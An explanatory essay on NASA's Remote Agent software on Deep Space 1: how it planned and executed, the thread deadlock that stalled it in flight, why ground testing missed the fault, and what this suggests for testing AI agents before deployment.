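# What failures of autonomous spacecraft software teach about testing AI agents before deployment

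## What is an onboard planner, and why compare it with an AI agent?

An onboard planner is software on a spacecraft that turns goals into a schedule of activities without waiting for instructions from the ground. NASA flew one on the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, and only a few spacecraft have carried one since. Some of this software failed in flight in ways that ground testing had not shown. That record is relevant to a newer kind of program, the AI agent, which is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Its developers also have to judge before release how it will behave in situations that no test has covered.

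### Why spacecraft plan for themselves

Most spacecraft carry out plans made on the ground. A team writes a command sequence, which is a list of timed instructions, checks it against the known operating rules and transmits it. The method works, but it takes a lot of people. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) puts the ground crews of the large Jupiter and Saturn missions of that era at 100 to 300. The method also depends on the team knowing roughly what state the spacecraft will be in when each command runs.

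Mars is on average 225 million kilometers from Earth, according to NASA, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes each way and nobody can steer a rover in real time. Contact is also intermittent. The Cassini probe had to enter orbit around Saturn while the planet blocked its line to Earth. A spacecraft that flies past an asteroid has only a short time to take pictures and cannot try again. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) explains that operators give a rover on Mars its instructions for one or more Martian days at a time.

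Even with good contact, operators on the ground would struggle to predict how long activities take. They allow generous time for each activity, and the next one starts at its fixed time even if the rover has long been idle. Gaines and colleagues cite a study of an earlier rover mission, Mars Science Laboratory, in which activities finished more than 20 percent early on average. While it waited, the rover used energy just to stay awake. Shortening the allowance is risky because an activity that runs over can cancel the next one and whatever depends on it. Operators chose durations long enough to keep such cancellations below one plan in 100.

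An onboard planner works out a response to a situation when it arises. Muscettola and colleagues rejected the alternative of writing a response to every contingency in advance, because the possible combinations of failures over a long mission are far too many to list. Traditional flight software relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that only one fault occurs at a time, and leaves other cases to people on the ground.

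The choice between the two approaches is a matter of degree. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, distinguishes six levels of autonomy for the software on Deep Space 1. At the lowest, operators send individual commands in real time. In the middle, they write a plan on the ground for the spacecraft to carry out. At the highest, they send only goals.

### From a goal to a command

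The software on Deep Space 1 was called Remote Agent, and it had three main parts. A planner and scheduler produced the plan. An executive carried out the plan by sending commands and checking their effects. A diagnosis program called Livingstone inferred each component's condition from commands and sensor readings. All three worked from explicit models, which are written descriptions of how the spacecraft is built and how it behaves. Engineers kept these models separate from the general-purpose search algorithms.

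Bernard and colleagues report that Remote Agent's mission profile for the flight held just two goals: work on orbit determination for an hour every day, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Orbit determination means finding out where the spacecraft is and where it is heading, which Deep Space 1 did by photographing asteroids. The goal didn't mention a camera or an asteroid, so Remote Agent had to work out the actions needed to meet it.

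A small component called the mission manager first picked out the goals for the coming days and passed them to the planner. The planner's model included the rule that orbit determination needs pictures of asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for suitable targets and added imaging tasks to the plan. Each of those tasks came with conditions. Muscettola and colleagues print the model's entry for taking a picture:

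- The camera must be idle immediately before and after.
- It must be healthy and switched to its ready mode throughout.
- The spacecraft must hold one orientation for the whole exposure.
- The task takes a set amount out of the available power.

Another rule forbade pictures while the engine was thrusting. If the spacecraft would be pointing elsewhere at the time, the planner added a turn, whose length depended on where it began and ended. The planner went on like this, undoing earlier choices when they led to a dead end, until the plan satisfied every condition. Producing one plan took 50 to 90 minutes on the probe's slow processor.

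The finished plan gave many start and end times as ranges. The executive set the exact times while carrying out the plan, depending on how long each activity actually took. One plan therefore allowed many execution paths. An execution path is the sequence of states, events and decisions that a program goes through in one run.

When the imaging task was due, the executive broke it into single commands to the flight software: switch the camera on, take a number of snapshots, and keep checking that the camera stays on. Livingstone received a copy of each command and predicted what the sensors should show next. After the command to switch on, for example, the switch and current sensors should both give readings that fit a working camera. If they did not, Livingstone searched its model for the most likely fault and then, at the executive's request, for the easiest repair, which could be as simple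 as sending the command again. The plan usually had enough slack to allow for this. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan that took the broken camera into account.

The spacecraft also had fault protection, which was separate from Remote Agent. This simple software put the spacecraft into a safe state when a reading crossed a limit. Engineers set Remote Agent to react slightly earlier than fault protection. If Remote Agent failed to clear a fault in time, fault protection would shut Remote Agent down and handle the fault.

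### Doing several things at once

While the camera takes a picture, another part of the spacecraft has to hold the camera steady, the engine has to stay off, and the executive has to monitor the camera's power switch. Remote Agent's executive managed such jobs with threads, which are sequences of instructions that a program runs at the same time. Threads make a program responsive, but they also introduce a class of faults that is hard to catch with ordinary testing.

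These faults can be illustrated by two cooks sharing a kitchen. Each follows a recipe, which represents a thread. The combined order of their steps is the interleaving, and it changes from one evening to the next even though the recipes stay the same. Suppose Ana sees that the oven is empty and goes to get her dish. Before she returns, Ben also sees an empty oven and goes to get his. Whoever comes back first gets the oven, and the other dinner is late. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two concurrent processes acts first.

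To prevent this, each cook must be able to look into the oven and put the dish in without the other interrupting. The equivalent in a program is a critical section, a stretch of code that must run without interruption by other threads that use the same data.

The cooks can also get stuck for good if Ana has the only pan and is waiting for the lid, while Ben has the lid and is waiting for the pan. This is a deadlock, in which two or more processes each wait for another, so none can proceed. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, reports that a missing critical section led to a race condition and then a deadlock on Deep Space 1.

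The cooks seldom reach for the oven within the same few seconds, so nothing goes wrong on most evenings. A hundred good dinners would not show that the routine is sound. The number of possible interleavings also grows very fast. Two threads of only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

### Testing on the ground

Engineers try out flight software on a testbed, a ground setup that stands in for the spacecraft. A testbed's fidelity is how closely it matches the spacecraft, and higher-fidelity testbeds are usually slower. The Deep Space 1 team could run Remote Agent on ordinary workstations with a simple simulator at up to 35 times real speed. The highest-fidelity testbeds had flight computers and spare flight hardware, but they ran only in real time and the team had to share them with other teams. Bernard and colleagues report that the team managed ten tests in four weeks on one of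 these testbeds.

The tests covered the expected course of events and off-nominal cases, such as a fault or a delay. Bernard and colleagues write that checking every situation would have taken an unmanageable number of tests. More than two decades later, the engineers who tested the planner on the Perseverance rover faced the same problem. Reich and Chien (2025) explain in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that the rover revises its schedule every hour while awake, and again whenever an activity departs far enough from the plan. Each revision can change the rest of the day, so the team had to choose which of the possible outcomes to test.

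### The spacecraft that have flown one

Later missions also separated the planner from the executive, but used different programs for these roles. The table below lists the main flights, according to Reich and Chien.

| Spacecraft | Planning software | Period of use | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 | Remote Agent | May 17–21, 1999 | Demonstration |
| Earth Observing-1 | CASPER planner with the SCL executive | 2003–2017 | Six-month demonstration, then the mission's main operations system |
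| IPEX, a small satellite | CASPER planner with a simple Linux-based executive | 2013–2014, about 14 months | Demonstration |
| ASTERIA, a small space telescope | MEXEC | September 4–20, 2019 | Demonstration |
| Perseverance, a Mars rover | Mars 2020 Onboard Planner | Since October 5, 2023 | Regular operations |

Accounts differ on how long Remote Agent was in control. Reich and Chien give 48 hours, while a press report by McHale gives 29 hours and then another six. McHale's total of 35 hours fits the chronology better, since the team stopped a planned two-day run early and followed it with a six-hour one.

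Some newer projects come close to belonging in the table. In February 2025, Reich and Chien listed two lunar rover missions, MoonRanger and CADRE, for that year. CADRE is to send three small rovers that divide the work of exploring a patch of ground among themselves, but Kanjumba (2026), in *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*, still described it as upcoming in September 2026. A demonstration called FAME, which coordinates observations across many satellites, began flying in the fall of 2024. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, includes shared scheduling among FAME's functions but does not specify how much of that scheduling runs in space.

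NASA has also used a language model in Mars operations. For two of Perseverance's drives, generative AI did the terrain analysis that human route planners normally do before they send a route to the rover. The model was Anthropic's Claude, according to *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*. It replaced a step in ground planning, so it was not an onboard planner.

### Where AI agents come in

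An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's tools, stores its state and enforces its permissions. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that crashes. The model receives the instruction as text and produces more text, which includes a request to open a file. The harness checks that the agent may read the file, opens it and adds the contents to the model's next input. The model then makes another request, perhaps to change a line or run the program, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it.

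An AI agent resembles Remote Agent fairly closely. In both, a person states a goal, one part of the system chooses the next actions, and another part carries them out and returns the results. The harness does much of what the executive and the flight software did on Deep Space 1. It may also run several tools or agents at once, and then it too has threads whose steps can interleave.

An onboard planner is comparable to an AI agent mainly because both choose sequences of actions that nobody wrote in advance. Engineers therefore cannot review those actions line by line beforehand, as they can with a prewritten command sequence. Nayak and colleagues report that people saw Remote Agent's ability to produce "new untested sequences" as a risk. Similarly, an AI agent that repairs programs chooses its tenth step based on what it found in the first nine, so testers can sample its execution paths but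 cannot list them all.

The biggest difference between an onboard planner and an AI agent is how they choose actions. The planner searches an explicit model of the spacecraft. An engineer can open Remote Agent's model, find the rule against taking pictures while the engine is thrusting, and correct it if necessary. As long as the rule is in the model and the search code works, the planner will not produce a plan that breaks it. A language model has no such explicit rules to search. What it has learned about files, programs or permissions is spread over billions of numerical weights, and a rule in its instructions makes a forbidden action less likely but not impossible, so firm limits have to come from the harness. This makes the planner easier to check, though how far lessons from one apply to the other is a separate question. But the advantage covers only the choice of actions. The executive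 that carried out Remote Agent's plans was ordinary concurrent code, as a harness often is, and on Deep Space 1 that code lacked a critical section.

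## What stopped Remote Agent on Deep Space 1?

Remote Agent stopped less than a day after taking control of the probe because two threads in its executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. The order of steps that caused this deadlock had never occurred in thousands of runs on the ground. The planner's search did not contribute to the deadlock, although the planner had caused some separate concern in the first hour.

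### A shorter experiment than planned

The team originally prepared two runs. The first, meant to build confidence, would last 12 hours, follow a plan written on the ground and not use the ion engine. The second would last six days and use onboard planning. In March 1999 the managers of Deep Space 1 set new conditions. They did not want Remote Agent to switch the camera off, because they were worried about thermal effects, and they wanted only about 12 hours of thrusting, to keep the probe on course for an asteroid encounter in July. Nayak and colleagues responded by compressing the six-day run into two days.

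The schedule then shrank too. The team had a three-week window from May 10, but on May 6 an anomaly sent the spacecraft into its safe state, and recovery took about a week. Managers also took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid. That left only the week of May 17, so the team dropped the 12-hour run and went straight to the two-day run. Bernard and colleagues see this decision as strong evidence that the project already trusted the software. It also meant Remote Agent's first hours in space were part of the full test.

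### Monday: an unexpected search and a simulated fault

Operators handed control to Remote Agent with a single command, RX2DYX01, according to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999), which the mission's chief engineer wrote as events unfolded. At 11:04 am Pacific time on Monday, May 17, telemetry (the data a spacecraft sends home) confirmed that the run had begun. Deep Space 1 was 120 million kilometers away, and a radio signal took just over 13 minutes to make the round trip.

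As the planner worked on its first plan, the team followed its search on a graph that plotted how far the search had advanced against the number of options it had examined. The line is a straight diagonal if the planner never has to undo a choice. For comparison, the team had the line from a ground testbed run the day before, under conditions it believed were identical. In flight the line left the diagonal because the planner was undoing many more choices than it had on the ground.

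This worry was reasonable, because earlier in 1999 the team had found cases in which the planner worked correctly but kept undoing and redoing choices until its time ran out. This time it finished with a correct plan. The team later traced the difference to a file from the navigation software that listed the asteroids to photograph. The spacecraft's copy differed from the testbed's, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem in flight than in the rehearsal.

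Bernard and colleagues and Rayman both credit the planner with coping with a last-minute change in its goals. That seems fair to the planner, but the rehearsal had not matched the flight, and the team found this out only because the graph looked wrong. Bernard and colleagues also write that the planner had never handled this combination of pictures, but tests had covered how it handled each picture individually, and confidence in complex behavior can grow from confidence in its components. The deadlock the next morning is a counterexample for concurrent code, because each thread ran as written and the failure came from how their steps were timed relative to each other.

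The team could not count on anything breaking during the experiment, so it simulated faults by feeding Remote Agent false sensor readings. In the first simulated fault, on Monday, the readings showed the camera's power switch stuck in the "on" position. Remote Agent tried several times to switch the camera off, then gave up on the plan and produced a second one that left the camera on and allowed for the extra power it used. The simulated fault lasted for the whole run, which also met the managers' request that Remote Agent not be able to switch the camera off.

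The second plan went well for many hours. The spacecraft turned to its target asteroids and photographed them while out of contact with Earth. It then turned to the direction needed for thrusting, and Remote Agent started the ion engine.

### Tuesday: the engine stays on

At about 7 am on Tuesday, May 18, the team realized that Remote Agent had not sent the command to end thrusting. The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger, which helps explain why fault protection did not activate. An engine can run smoothly for longer than planned without pushing any reading past a limit. The team noticed the missing command because they had a prediction of what Remote Agent should do and when.

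Remote Agent's telemetry quickly narrowed the search because it reported each significant event and let the team follow the messages between components. Bernard and colleagues write that the team could see at once that Remote Agent was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan. The team could rule out that it had deliberately abandoned the plan or had merely failed to send one command. But a ground display meant to show which activities were finished and which were under way gave a partly wrong picture of the plan, because its programmers had not allowed for missing data packets.

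The operators left the software as it was, because trying to restart it could have destroyed the evidence. They asked for more information by sending individual commands to the executive. Ron Garret, who designed the executive's programming language, recalled much later in *LISP in Space*, a podcast interview with Bell, that they first requested a list of all running processes and what each was waiting for. One was waiting for something that should already have happened, which made the cause almost obvious. Every batch of commands had to go through several layers of management before an operator could send it.

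JPL's press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) credits Remote Agent with supplying all the clues and quotes a team member who said the software had provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. The technical papers instead describe people who read telemetry, sent queries and then found the fault in the code. Their account is more believable because the software had no model of its own threads with which to diagnose them.

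The team had identified the cause by the time it ended the run late on Tuesday afternoon. Remote Agent had issued a back-up command when it turned the engine on, and that command shut the engine off. By this point the experiment had met about 70 percent of its objectives.

Garret recalls that the team injected an event that freed the blocked process and that the run continued. But Rayman's log, written the next day, and both of the team's papers report that the experiment stopped. Garret also puts the signal delay at an hour, while Rayman puts it at 13.5 minutes, so the records from 1999 are more reliable here.

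### How the two threads blocked each other

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues published the few relevant lines of the faulty code in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, with the names changed for confidentiality. The lines show the loop of one thread, which exchanges signals with another. We call them thread A and thread B here. Thread B signals event 1 when there is something new for thread A, and thread A signals event 2 when it has dealt with it.

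Event 1 has a counter that goes up by one with every signal. Thread A keeps a copy of the last value it saw. Its loop works like this:

1. Compare the counter of event 1 with the copy.
2. If they are equal, nothing new has happened, so sleep until the next signal of event 1. If they differ, skip the sleep.
3. Update the copy.
4. Do the work.
5. Signal event 2 and start again.

A signal wakes only a thread that is already asleep. If it comes while thread A is busy, it has no effect and is not repeated. The programmer had allowed for this with the counter, which records that the signal came, so thread A finds a difference at its next check and does not go to sleep. But the counter helps only if the signal comes before the check. A signal is still missed if it comes in the short gap between step 1 and step 2, when thread A has found nothing new but is not yet asleep.

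The table shows two interleavings of the same code. Both begin with the counter and the copy at 7.

| Step | Harmless interleaving | Interleaving that ends in deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A compares the counter with its copy. Both are 7. | A compares the counter with its copy. Both are 7. |
| 2 | A goes to sleep until event 1. | B signals event 1. The counter rises to 8, but A is not asleep, so the signal wakes nobody. |
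| 3 | B signals event 1. The counter rises to 8 and A wakes. | B goes to sleep until event 2. |
| 4 | B goes to sleep until event 2. | A goes to sleep until event 1, on the strength of its earlier check. |
| 5 | A updates its copy to 8, does the work and signals event 2. B wakes. | Neither thread can run. A waits for a signal from B, and B waits for a signal from A. |

In the deadlock, the counter stands at 8 and the copy at 7. The information that would release thread A is already in memory, and thread A would find it by running the check once more. It can't do so while it is asleep. One more signal of event 1 would wake it, but thread B sends that signal and is itself asleep. (The rescue that Garret describes would therefore have been possible in principle, even if the records show that the run ended.)

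The remedy is a critical section around steps 1 and 2, so that no other thread can act between the check and the sleep. Thread B's signal can then arrive at only two points:

- **Before the check.** The counter is at 8 and the copy at 7, so thread A skips the sleep and gets on with the work.
- **After thread A has gone to sleep.** The signal wakes it in the normal way.

The harmful order in the right-hand column can no longer occur. The critical section must end at the moment thread A goes to sleep; otherwise thread B could never run and send its signal.

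The protection must cover the check and the wait together. Havelund and colleagues rebuilt the code in Java, and in their version each individual wait or signal was protected from interruption. Deadlock was still possible because the check was outside that protection.

Garret says the critical section was missing because a programmer who worked for him had bypassed the executive's own language. Garret had designed that language so that programs written purely in it could not deadlock, and he says the team even had a formal proof of this. The programmer could not get the behavior he needed from it, so he called a more basic function in Lisp, the general-purpose language underneath, which the proof did not cover. Garret blames himself for never making it clear that the programmer must not do this. The published lines are at least consistent with his account, since they read the counter with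 a double colon, the Lisp notation for accessing another package's internals. Still, this is one man's recollection from decades later, and it is less certain than the deadlock itself. Havelund and colleagues had also found the same error pattern in another part of the executive in 1997, two years before the flight.

The final report by Bernard and colleagues places both deadlocked threads in the executive, the code that carries out plans. The first messages to reach Havelund and colleagues had instead described a "handshaking" problem between a planner process and an executive process. By Tuesday morning the planner had produced two usable plans, but the executive stopped partway through the second. A better search algorithm in the planner would not have helped. A plan written on the ground might have run into the same deadlock, because the executive would still have had to carry it out.

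### Flying again without the patch

The team wrote a patch on Tuesday as soon as it knew the cause. Over about ten hours that night, it designed a new six-hour run to cover the remaining 30 percent of the objectives and tested the run and the patch together on a medium-fidelity testbed. On Wednesday it took both to the project's managers, who accepted the new run but refused the patch.

Bernard and colleagues give two reasons for the refusal. The patch had not been tested enough to give adequate confidence, and experience on the ground testbeds suggested that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. Rayman writes in his log that there was not enough time to fix the bug. The two accounts are consistent if fixing the bug includes testing the patch properly.

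The managers' decision also followed an earlier practice. From January 1999, every change to Remote Agent's code needed the approval of a board of senior team members, who examined the exact lines and voted. The program had already been through several rounds of tests, and there was less and less time to repeat them after a change. The board could approve modified code with little evidence that it worked as a whole, or keep the tested code and choose a flight plan that would avoid the known bug. It turned down 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. Even without a deadline, such a board would have found it hard to approve a patch written in an afternoon for the part of the program that controls timing between threads.

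The estimate that the deadlock would not recur is the weaker of the two reasons. It rested on the same ground testbeds that had never produced the deadlock, which had occurred in flight within 20 hours. A single event is a poor basis for a rate, but one deadlock per 20 hours would mean roughly a one-in-four chance of another in six hours (1 − e^(−6/20) ≈ 0.26). The real chance could have been far lower, since it depended on how often the threads went through the risky steps and on the exact timing each time, and nobody had measured either in flight.

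The decision was defensible because a second deadlock would have done little harm. The first had left the spacecraft healthy. The team also wrote and tested a contingency procedure for the rerun, and expected it to meet most of the objectives even if the deadlock came back. Bernard and colleagues state the procedure's purpose but not its steps.

From the start, the engineers had built in a safeguard that let a single command disable Remote Agent completely. Either the ground or the onboard fault protection could send the command. It worked without any action by Remote Agent, because all messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft passed through a small manager program in the ordinary flight software. To end the experiment, the manager first cut off these messages and then stopped Remote Agent. Nayak and colleagues call this safeguard an important factor in convincing the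 project that controllers could easily take the spacecraft back.

With this safeguard in place, Bernard and colleagues saw only two ways Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft. It could use too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or it could send improper commands. The team tested the first danger by making Remote Agent run a script written to consume those resources. For the second, engineers reviewed the commands from runs of the expected scenario, and a program checked them against the flight rules.

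The disable command limited the damage that Remote Agent could do, but it did not show that Remote Agent had stalled. The project relied on people to notice that by comparing the telemetry with what they expected to see. This was adequate on Deep Space 1 because the engine could safely run for a few more hours. During a maneuver with a tight deadline, such as entering orbit around a planet, the same silent stall could have caused the mission to fail.

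### Friday: the rerun and the lost message

The second run began at 7:15 am Pacific time on Friday, May 21, according to NASA. The team had prepared three more simulated failures, each of which called for a different response. Rayman reports that Remote Agent handled all of them:

- An electronics unit stopped responding, and Remote Agent reactivated it.
- A sensor gave a false reading, and Remote Agent identified the sensor as the faulty part and not the device it was measuring.
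- One of the small thrusters that control the spacecraft's orientation stuck closed, and Remote Agent switched to a control mode that did not need it.

The deadlock did not recur, but another problem arose when Remote Agent tried to start the ion engine. Starting the engine takes several preparatory commands, and Remote Agent waits for confirmation of each before continuing. The engine carried out one of these commands correctly, but the confirmation never reached Remote Agent. Remote Agent therefore stopped the start-up sequence, sent the engine no further commands and continued with the rest of its plan. From then on, its record of the engine's state was wrong.

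Both Rayman and Nayak and colleagues point out that this was the right response given the information it had. The mismatch was harmless. Telemetry showed that the missing item was a single message from one of the monitors, the small programs that pass sensor values to Remote Agent. The message was lost somewhere between the flight software and the manager program. The team was still investigating on May 28, and according to the final report, nobody has determined the cause.

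The team had known about this weakness, unlike the deadlock. Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages because the monitors did not repeat their values at regular intervals. Periodic repeats would have soon corrected the wrong record, but the team had judged them outside the scope of an experiment.

In both the lost message and the deadlock, part of the software missed a notice that it depended on and that came only once, though there is no evidence that the two failures had the same cause. The correct information was still available on the spacecraft. Thread A could have found it in the counter, and Remote Agent could have found it by reading the engine's state again. A routine that periodically checked the actual state would have recovered from either failure without knowing why the notice was missing. For the deadlock, a time limit on the sleep could have been enough, because thread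 A would then have run its check again.

The team reported that the two runs together met 100 percent of the objectives, which is accurate for the list it drew up before the flight. That list included planning on board, recovering from failures and replanning after a failure. It did not require a complete period of thrusting, and Remote Agent never completed one. On Tuesday the executive stalled before it could shut the engine down on schedule, and on Friday the engine never started.

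## Why did ground testing miss the fault?

Ground testing missed the deadlock mainly because the tests did not control the order in which the executive's threads ran their steps. The team chose the goals, starting conditions and faults for each test, but the timing of the threads depended on the computer and what else it was running. More than 99 percent of the runs were on computers that only loosely resembled the one on the spacecraft. The team also focused its tests on the models of the spacecraft and largely assumed that the code using them worked.

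### Many cheap runs and a few realistic ones

The team ran its tests on several testbeds, most of which had nicknames. Bernard and colleagues list the number of tests run on each testbed and the number of software releases for which the team repeated them. The last column of the table multiplies these two numbers.

| Testbed | Fidelity | Ready | Tests | Releases tested | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
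| Unix workstations | Lowest | August 1997 | 269, planner only | 6 | 1,614 |
| Babybed | Very low | February 1998 | More than 300 | 6 | More than 1,800 |
| Papabed | Medium | November 1998 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Hotbench | High | March 1999 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| DS1 testbed | High | April 1999 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The test program totaled about 3,450 runs, of which only 32, or 0.9 percent, used a testbed of medium or high fidelity. Bernard and colleagues list ten Papabed tests in their summary but six where they describe them, which would reduce the 32 to 28. The Babybed figure seems to include runs on Radbed, a similar testbed with the same type of processor as the spacecraft. Four engineers working half time completed the whole program in six months.

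Nayak and colleagues draw this arrangement as a pyramid. The team tried a wide range of goals and faults on the low-fidelity testbeds, which form the base. On Papabed, which ran the real flight software with simulated hardware, it tried only the faults that were most likely or could do the most harm to the experiment. It kept Hotbench and the DS1 testbed for the expected course of events, a few safety requirements and some checks of performance and timing. The team deliberately ran most tests on lower-fidelity testbeds because the high-fidelity ones were too scarce, as Smith, Millar and colleagues explained before the flight in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*.

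Hotbench was also hard to configure correctly, and it was slow because the actual flight software could not skip idle hours. At ten tests in four weeks, one round of the 300 Babybed tests would have taken 120 weeks on Hotbench. On the low-fidelity testbeds, a full round took about a week because the simulator skipped idle periods and an automatic tool ran tests overnight.

Tests of the whole system were also slow, because the team had no efficient way to create new scenarios and each test replayed the standard one up to the point of interest. Testing a thruster failure during a turn, for example, took at least six hours, since the first turn came about six hours into the scenario.

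The team had a good argument for trusting tests on the less realistic testbeds. On every testbed, Remote Agent exchanged commands and readings with the rest of the spacecraft through the same interfaces and could receive the same range of replies. Only the realism of the replies improved from one testbed to the next. So if Remote Agent reacted correctly to a stuck switch on Babybed, it should also do so on the spacecraft.

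This argument is convincing for the decisions of the planner and of Livingstone, which depend on the content of messages. It does not extend to the deadlock, which arose between two threads inside the executive and needed no unusual message from outside. The deadlock depended on exactly when one thread paused and another resumed, and identical interfaces did not keep that timing the same.

### The same test in a different order

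A conventional test supplies inputs and compares the outputs with the expected outputs. This works well for a program that always takes the same steps for the same inputs. *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (Pecheur, 2000) uses Remote Agent as an example to explain why this is not enough for concurrent software. The computer may switch between threads at different moments in each run, so the same inputs can lead to different execution paths. A test that has passed could fail the next time, even if the tester changes nothing.

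The deadlock could happen only if thread B sent its signal in the short gap between thread A's check and thread A's sleep. The test inputs did not control that timing. Havelund and colleagues describe thread scheduling during tests as "totally uncontrolled" and highly sensitive to the operating system and to other running tasks.

Remote Agent's processor and the software running alongside it differed a good deal between the ground and the spacecraft. In flight, Remote Agent could use up to 45 percent of a 20-megahertz processor, which it shared with the flight software. On the ground testbed called Babybed, it ran on a faster processor of another type, alongside a simple simulator. It first ran with the real flight software in November 1998, on another testbed called Papabed, and it was another month before it could produce and carry out a plan there.

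Nayak and colleagues also describe a change to how Lisp, the language Remote Agent was written in, shared the processor among threads. Lisp originally relied on a frequent external wake-up signal, and at each wake-up it could pause one thread and resume another. That signal went against the flight software's design principles, so the team switched Lisp to a less frequent one. A change like this moves the points at which threads interrupt each other, so it could have made the deadlock more or less likely.

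More realistic tests would not necessarily have caught the fault. Before the flight, the team held two dress rehearsals with the operations staff, running Remote Agent on Hotbench, which had flight-type computers connected to spare flight hardware. In one rehearsal, Remote Agent ran the entire two-day scenario without deadlocking.

The spacecraft's timing may have differed even from Hotbench's in a way that made the deadlock more likely, or the deadlock may have been rare everywhere and happened in flight by chance. We can't tell which explanation is right, because 22 high-fidelity test runs and a few rehearsals are too few to measure how often such a rare event occurs. A better testbed would help only if the spacecraft's timing made the deadlock more likely, while controlling the order in which the threads run would help in either case.

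### What the clean record consisted of

The sources use different units to describe how much ground testing passed without the fault appearing. Muscettola, one of the planner's developers, told JPL that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth, which is close to the total of 3,450 in the table. Bernard et al. and Nayak et al. instead report thousands of "races", occasions on which the two threads competed. Havelund et al. also mention thousands of runs, and add that system-level testing on JPL's flight system testbed lasted more than 300 hours.

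The figure of 3,000 runs makes the evidence look stronger than it was. The 1,614 runs on Unix workstations tested only the planner, so they could not have produced a deadlock in the executive. The team spread the remaining runs, about 1,830, over six releases to check that each new version still worked. One round of every test in the table is only about 590 runs, of which about 320 tested more than the planner.

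The number of races is harder to judge. Thread A repeated its loop, so one run could contain many races, and longer runs could contain more. The 300 hours are at least plausible because they average about nine hours for each of the 32 medium- or high-fidelity runs, which fits tests that ran in real time.

### Testing the models and trusting the engines

Each part of Remote Agent combined a model of the spacecraft with an engine, the general-purpose code that used the model. The team chose its tests to exercise the models. The low-fidelity tests included 54 for the planner, 110 for Livingstone and 20 for all the parts together. The team reused the planner's and Livingstone's tests for the executive. The engines ran in all of these tests, but the team hadn't designed any of them to strain the engines.

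Bernard and colleagues defend this as a reasonable use of limited resources, because code that has stayed the same for years is probably robust if many different models and scenarios have used it. They add that newer code lacks that assurance, and the faulty code was fairly new. According to Havelund and colleagues, the team wrote it after their first check of the executive in the spring of 1997.

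The team got no warning from the problem reports. Fewer than 10 percent of the reports on the planner concerned its engine, and hardly any were caused by the executive's command language. Low counts can mean that the code is sound, but they could also result from tests that rarely strained it. Garret recalls in his CoRecursive interview that the ground tests and the formal proof together had made the team very confident, although the proof did not cover the code that failed.

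Tests aimed at the executive's engine might still have missed the deadlock, because they too would have left the order in which the threads ran to chance. They would have needed to force the threads to run in orders likely to cause trouble. Bernard and colleagues conclude that concurrent engines need formal methods, which analyze a program's logic mathematically. These methods are expensive, but a project can spread the cost over several missions because the engines stay the same and only the models change.

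### A new flight plan after the tests had ended

The team kept the number of tests manageable by testing variations on the scenario it expected to fly. This gave good evidence about that scenario but little about any other. The weakness became important in March 1999, when formal testing was over and the managers' new conditions turned the six-day scenario into a two-day one.

The shorter scenario was harder for the planner. In the six-day version, activities had slack between them, so the planner could usually fit in the next one without undoing an earlier choice. In the two-day version, it often had to undo earlier choices, and sometimes it kept searching until its time ran out. The testers had also assumed that a turn lasted at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour.

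*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, by Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), contradicts itself about what the new scenario revealed. According to one passage, it exposed no new bugs, but according to another, it caused new failures to find a plan in time. Evidence from Nayak and colleagues supports the second account. They count 22 change requests for the planner in 1999, most of them about searches that ran out of time.

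Losing the 12-hour run removed a chance to watch the executive in space with less at stake. That run might have exposed the deadlock early, but it would have involved no thrusting and lasted only a quarter as long as the two-day run, so it could easily have finished without triggering the deadlock.

Problems found late were also less likely to be fixed. The team filed 91 problem reports between January and April 1999, largely because it had only recently started working with the real flight software. By then the change board had to approve every fix, and it refused 18 of 66 requests, mostly because there was too little time to retest the changed program. In some cases, instead of fixing a known problem, the team adopted an operating rule that kept the spacecraft out of situations that could trigger it.

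This policy does not explain why testing missed the deadlock, because the board ruled only on bugs that had been reported. The 48 changes it approved were also risky, because they were made after most of the testing. The bigger problem was that the most realistic testbeds became available last. Papabed was ready six months before the flight and the DS1 testbed one month before, so the tests most likely to reveal surprises came when the team was least able to act on the results.

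### Every pair of values, but not every triple

The planner's tests had another weakness, unrelated to threads. Smith and colleagues described the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the condition of the camera and the length of a turn, and picked a few values for each. Those values can combine in about 30 billion ways, including some that are impossible in practice.

The testers therefore used all-pairs testing, which selects a small set of tests that includes every pair of values from any two parameters. This took 126 tests. Another 119 tests each changed one parameter of the standard scenario, which made the cause of a failure easier to find. A further 22 tests covered the planner's interfaces.

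A smaller example shows what all-pairs testing can miss. Three parameters with ten values each, numbered 0 to 9, have 1,000 possible combinations but only 300 pairs of values, 100 for each of the three ways to choose two parameters. Each test covers three pairs, so 100 tests can cover all 300 if no pair occurs twice. One way to do this is to test every combination of the first two values, with the third value set to the last digit of their sum. The other 900 combinations remain untested.

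Now suppose the planner fails only when the values are 3, 4 and 8. The tests include these:

- **3, 4, 7** covers the first and second values of the failing combination.
- **3, 5, 8** covers the first and third.
- **4, 4, 8** covers the second and third.

All 100 tests pass because the rule always puts a 7 after 3 and 4, so the failing combination never comes up. The tests cover every pair but only 10 percent of the 1,000 triples.

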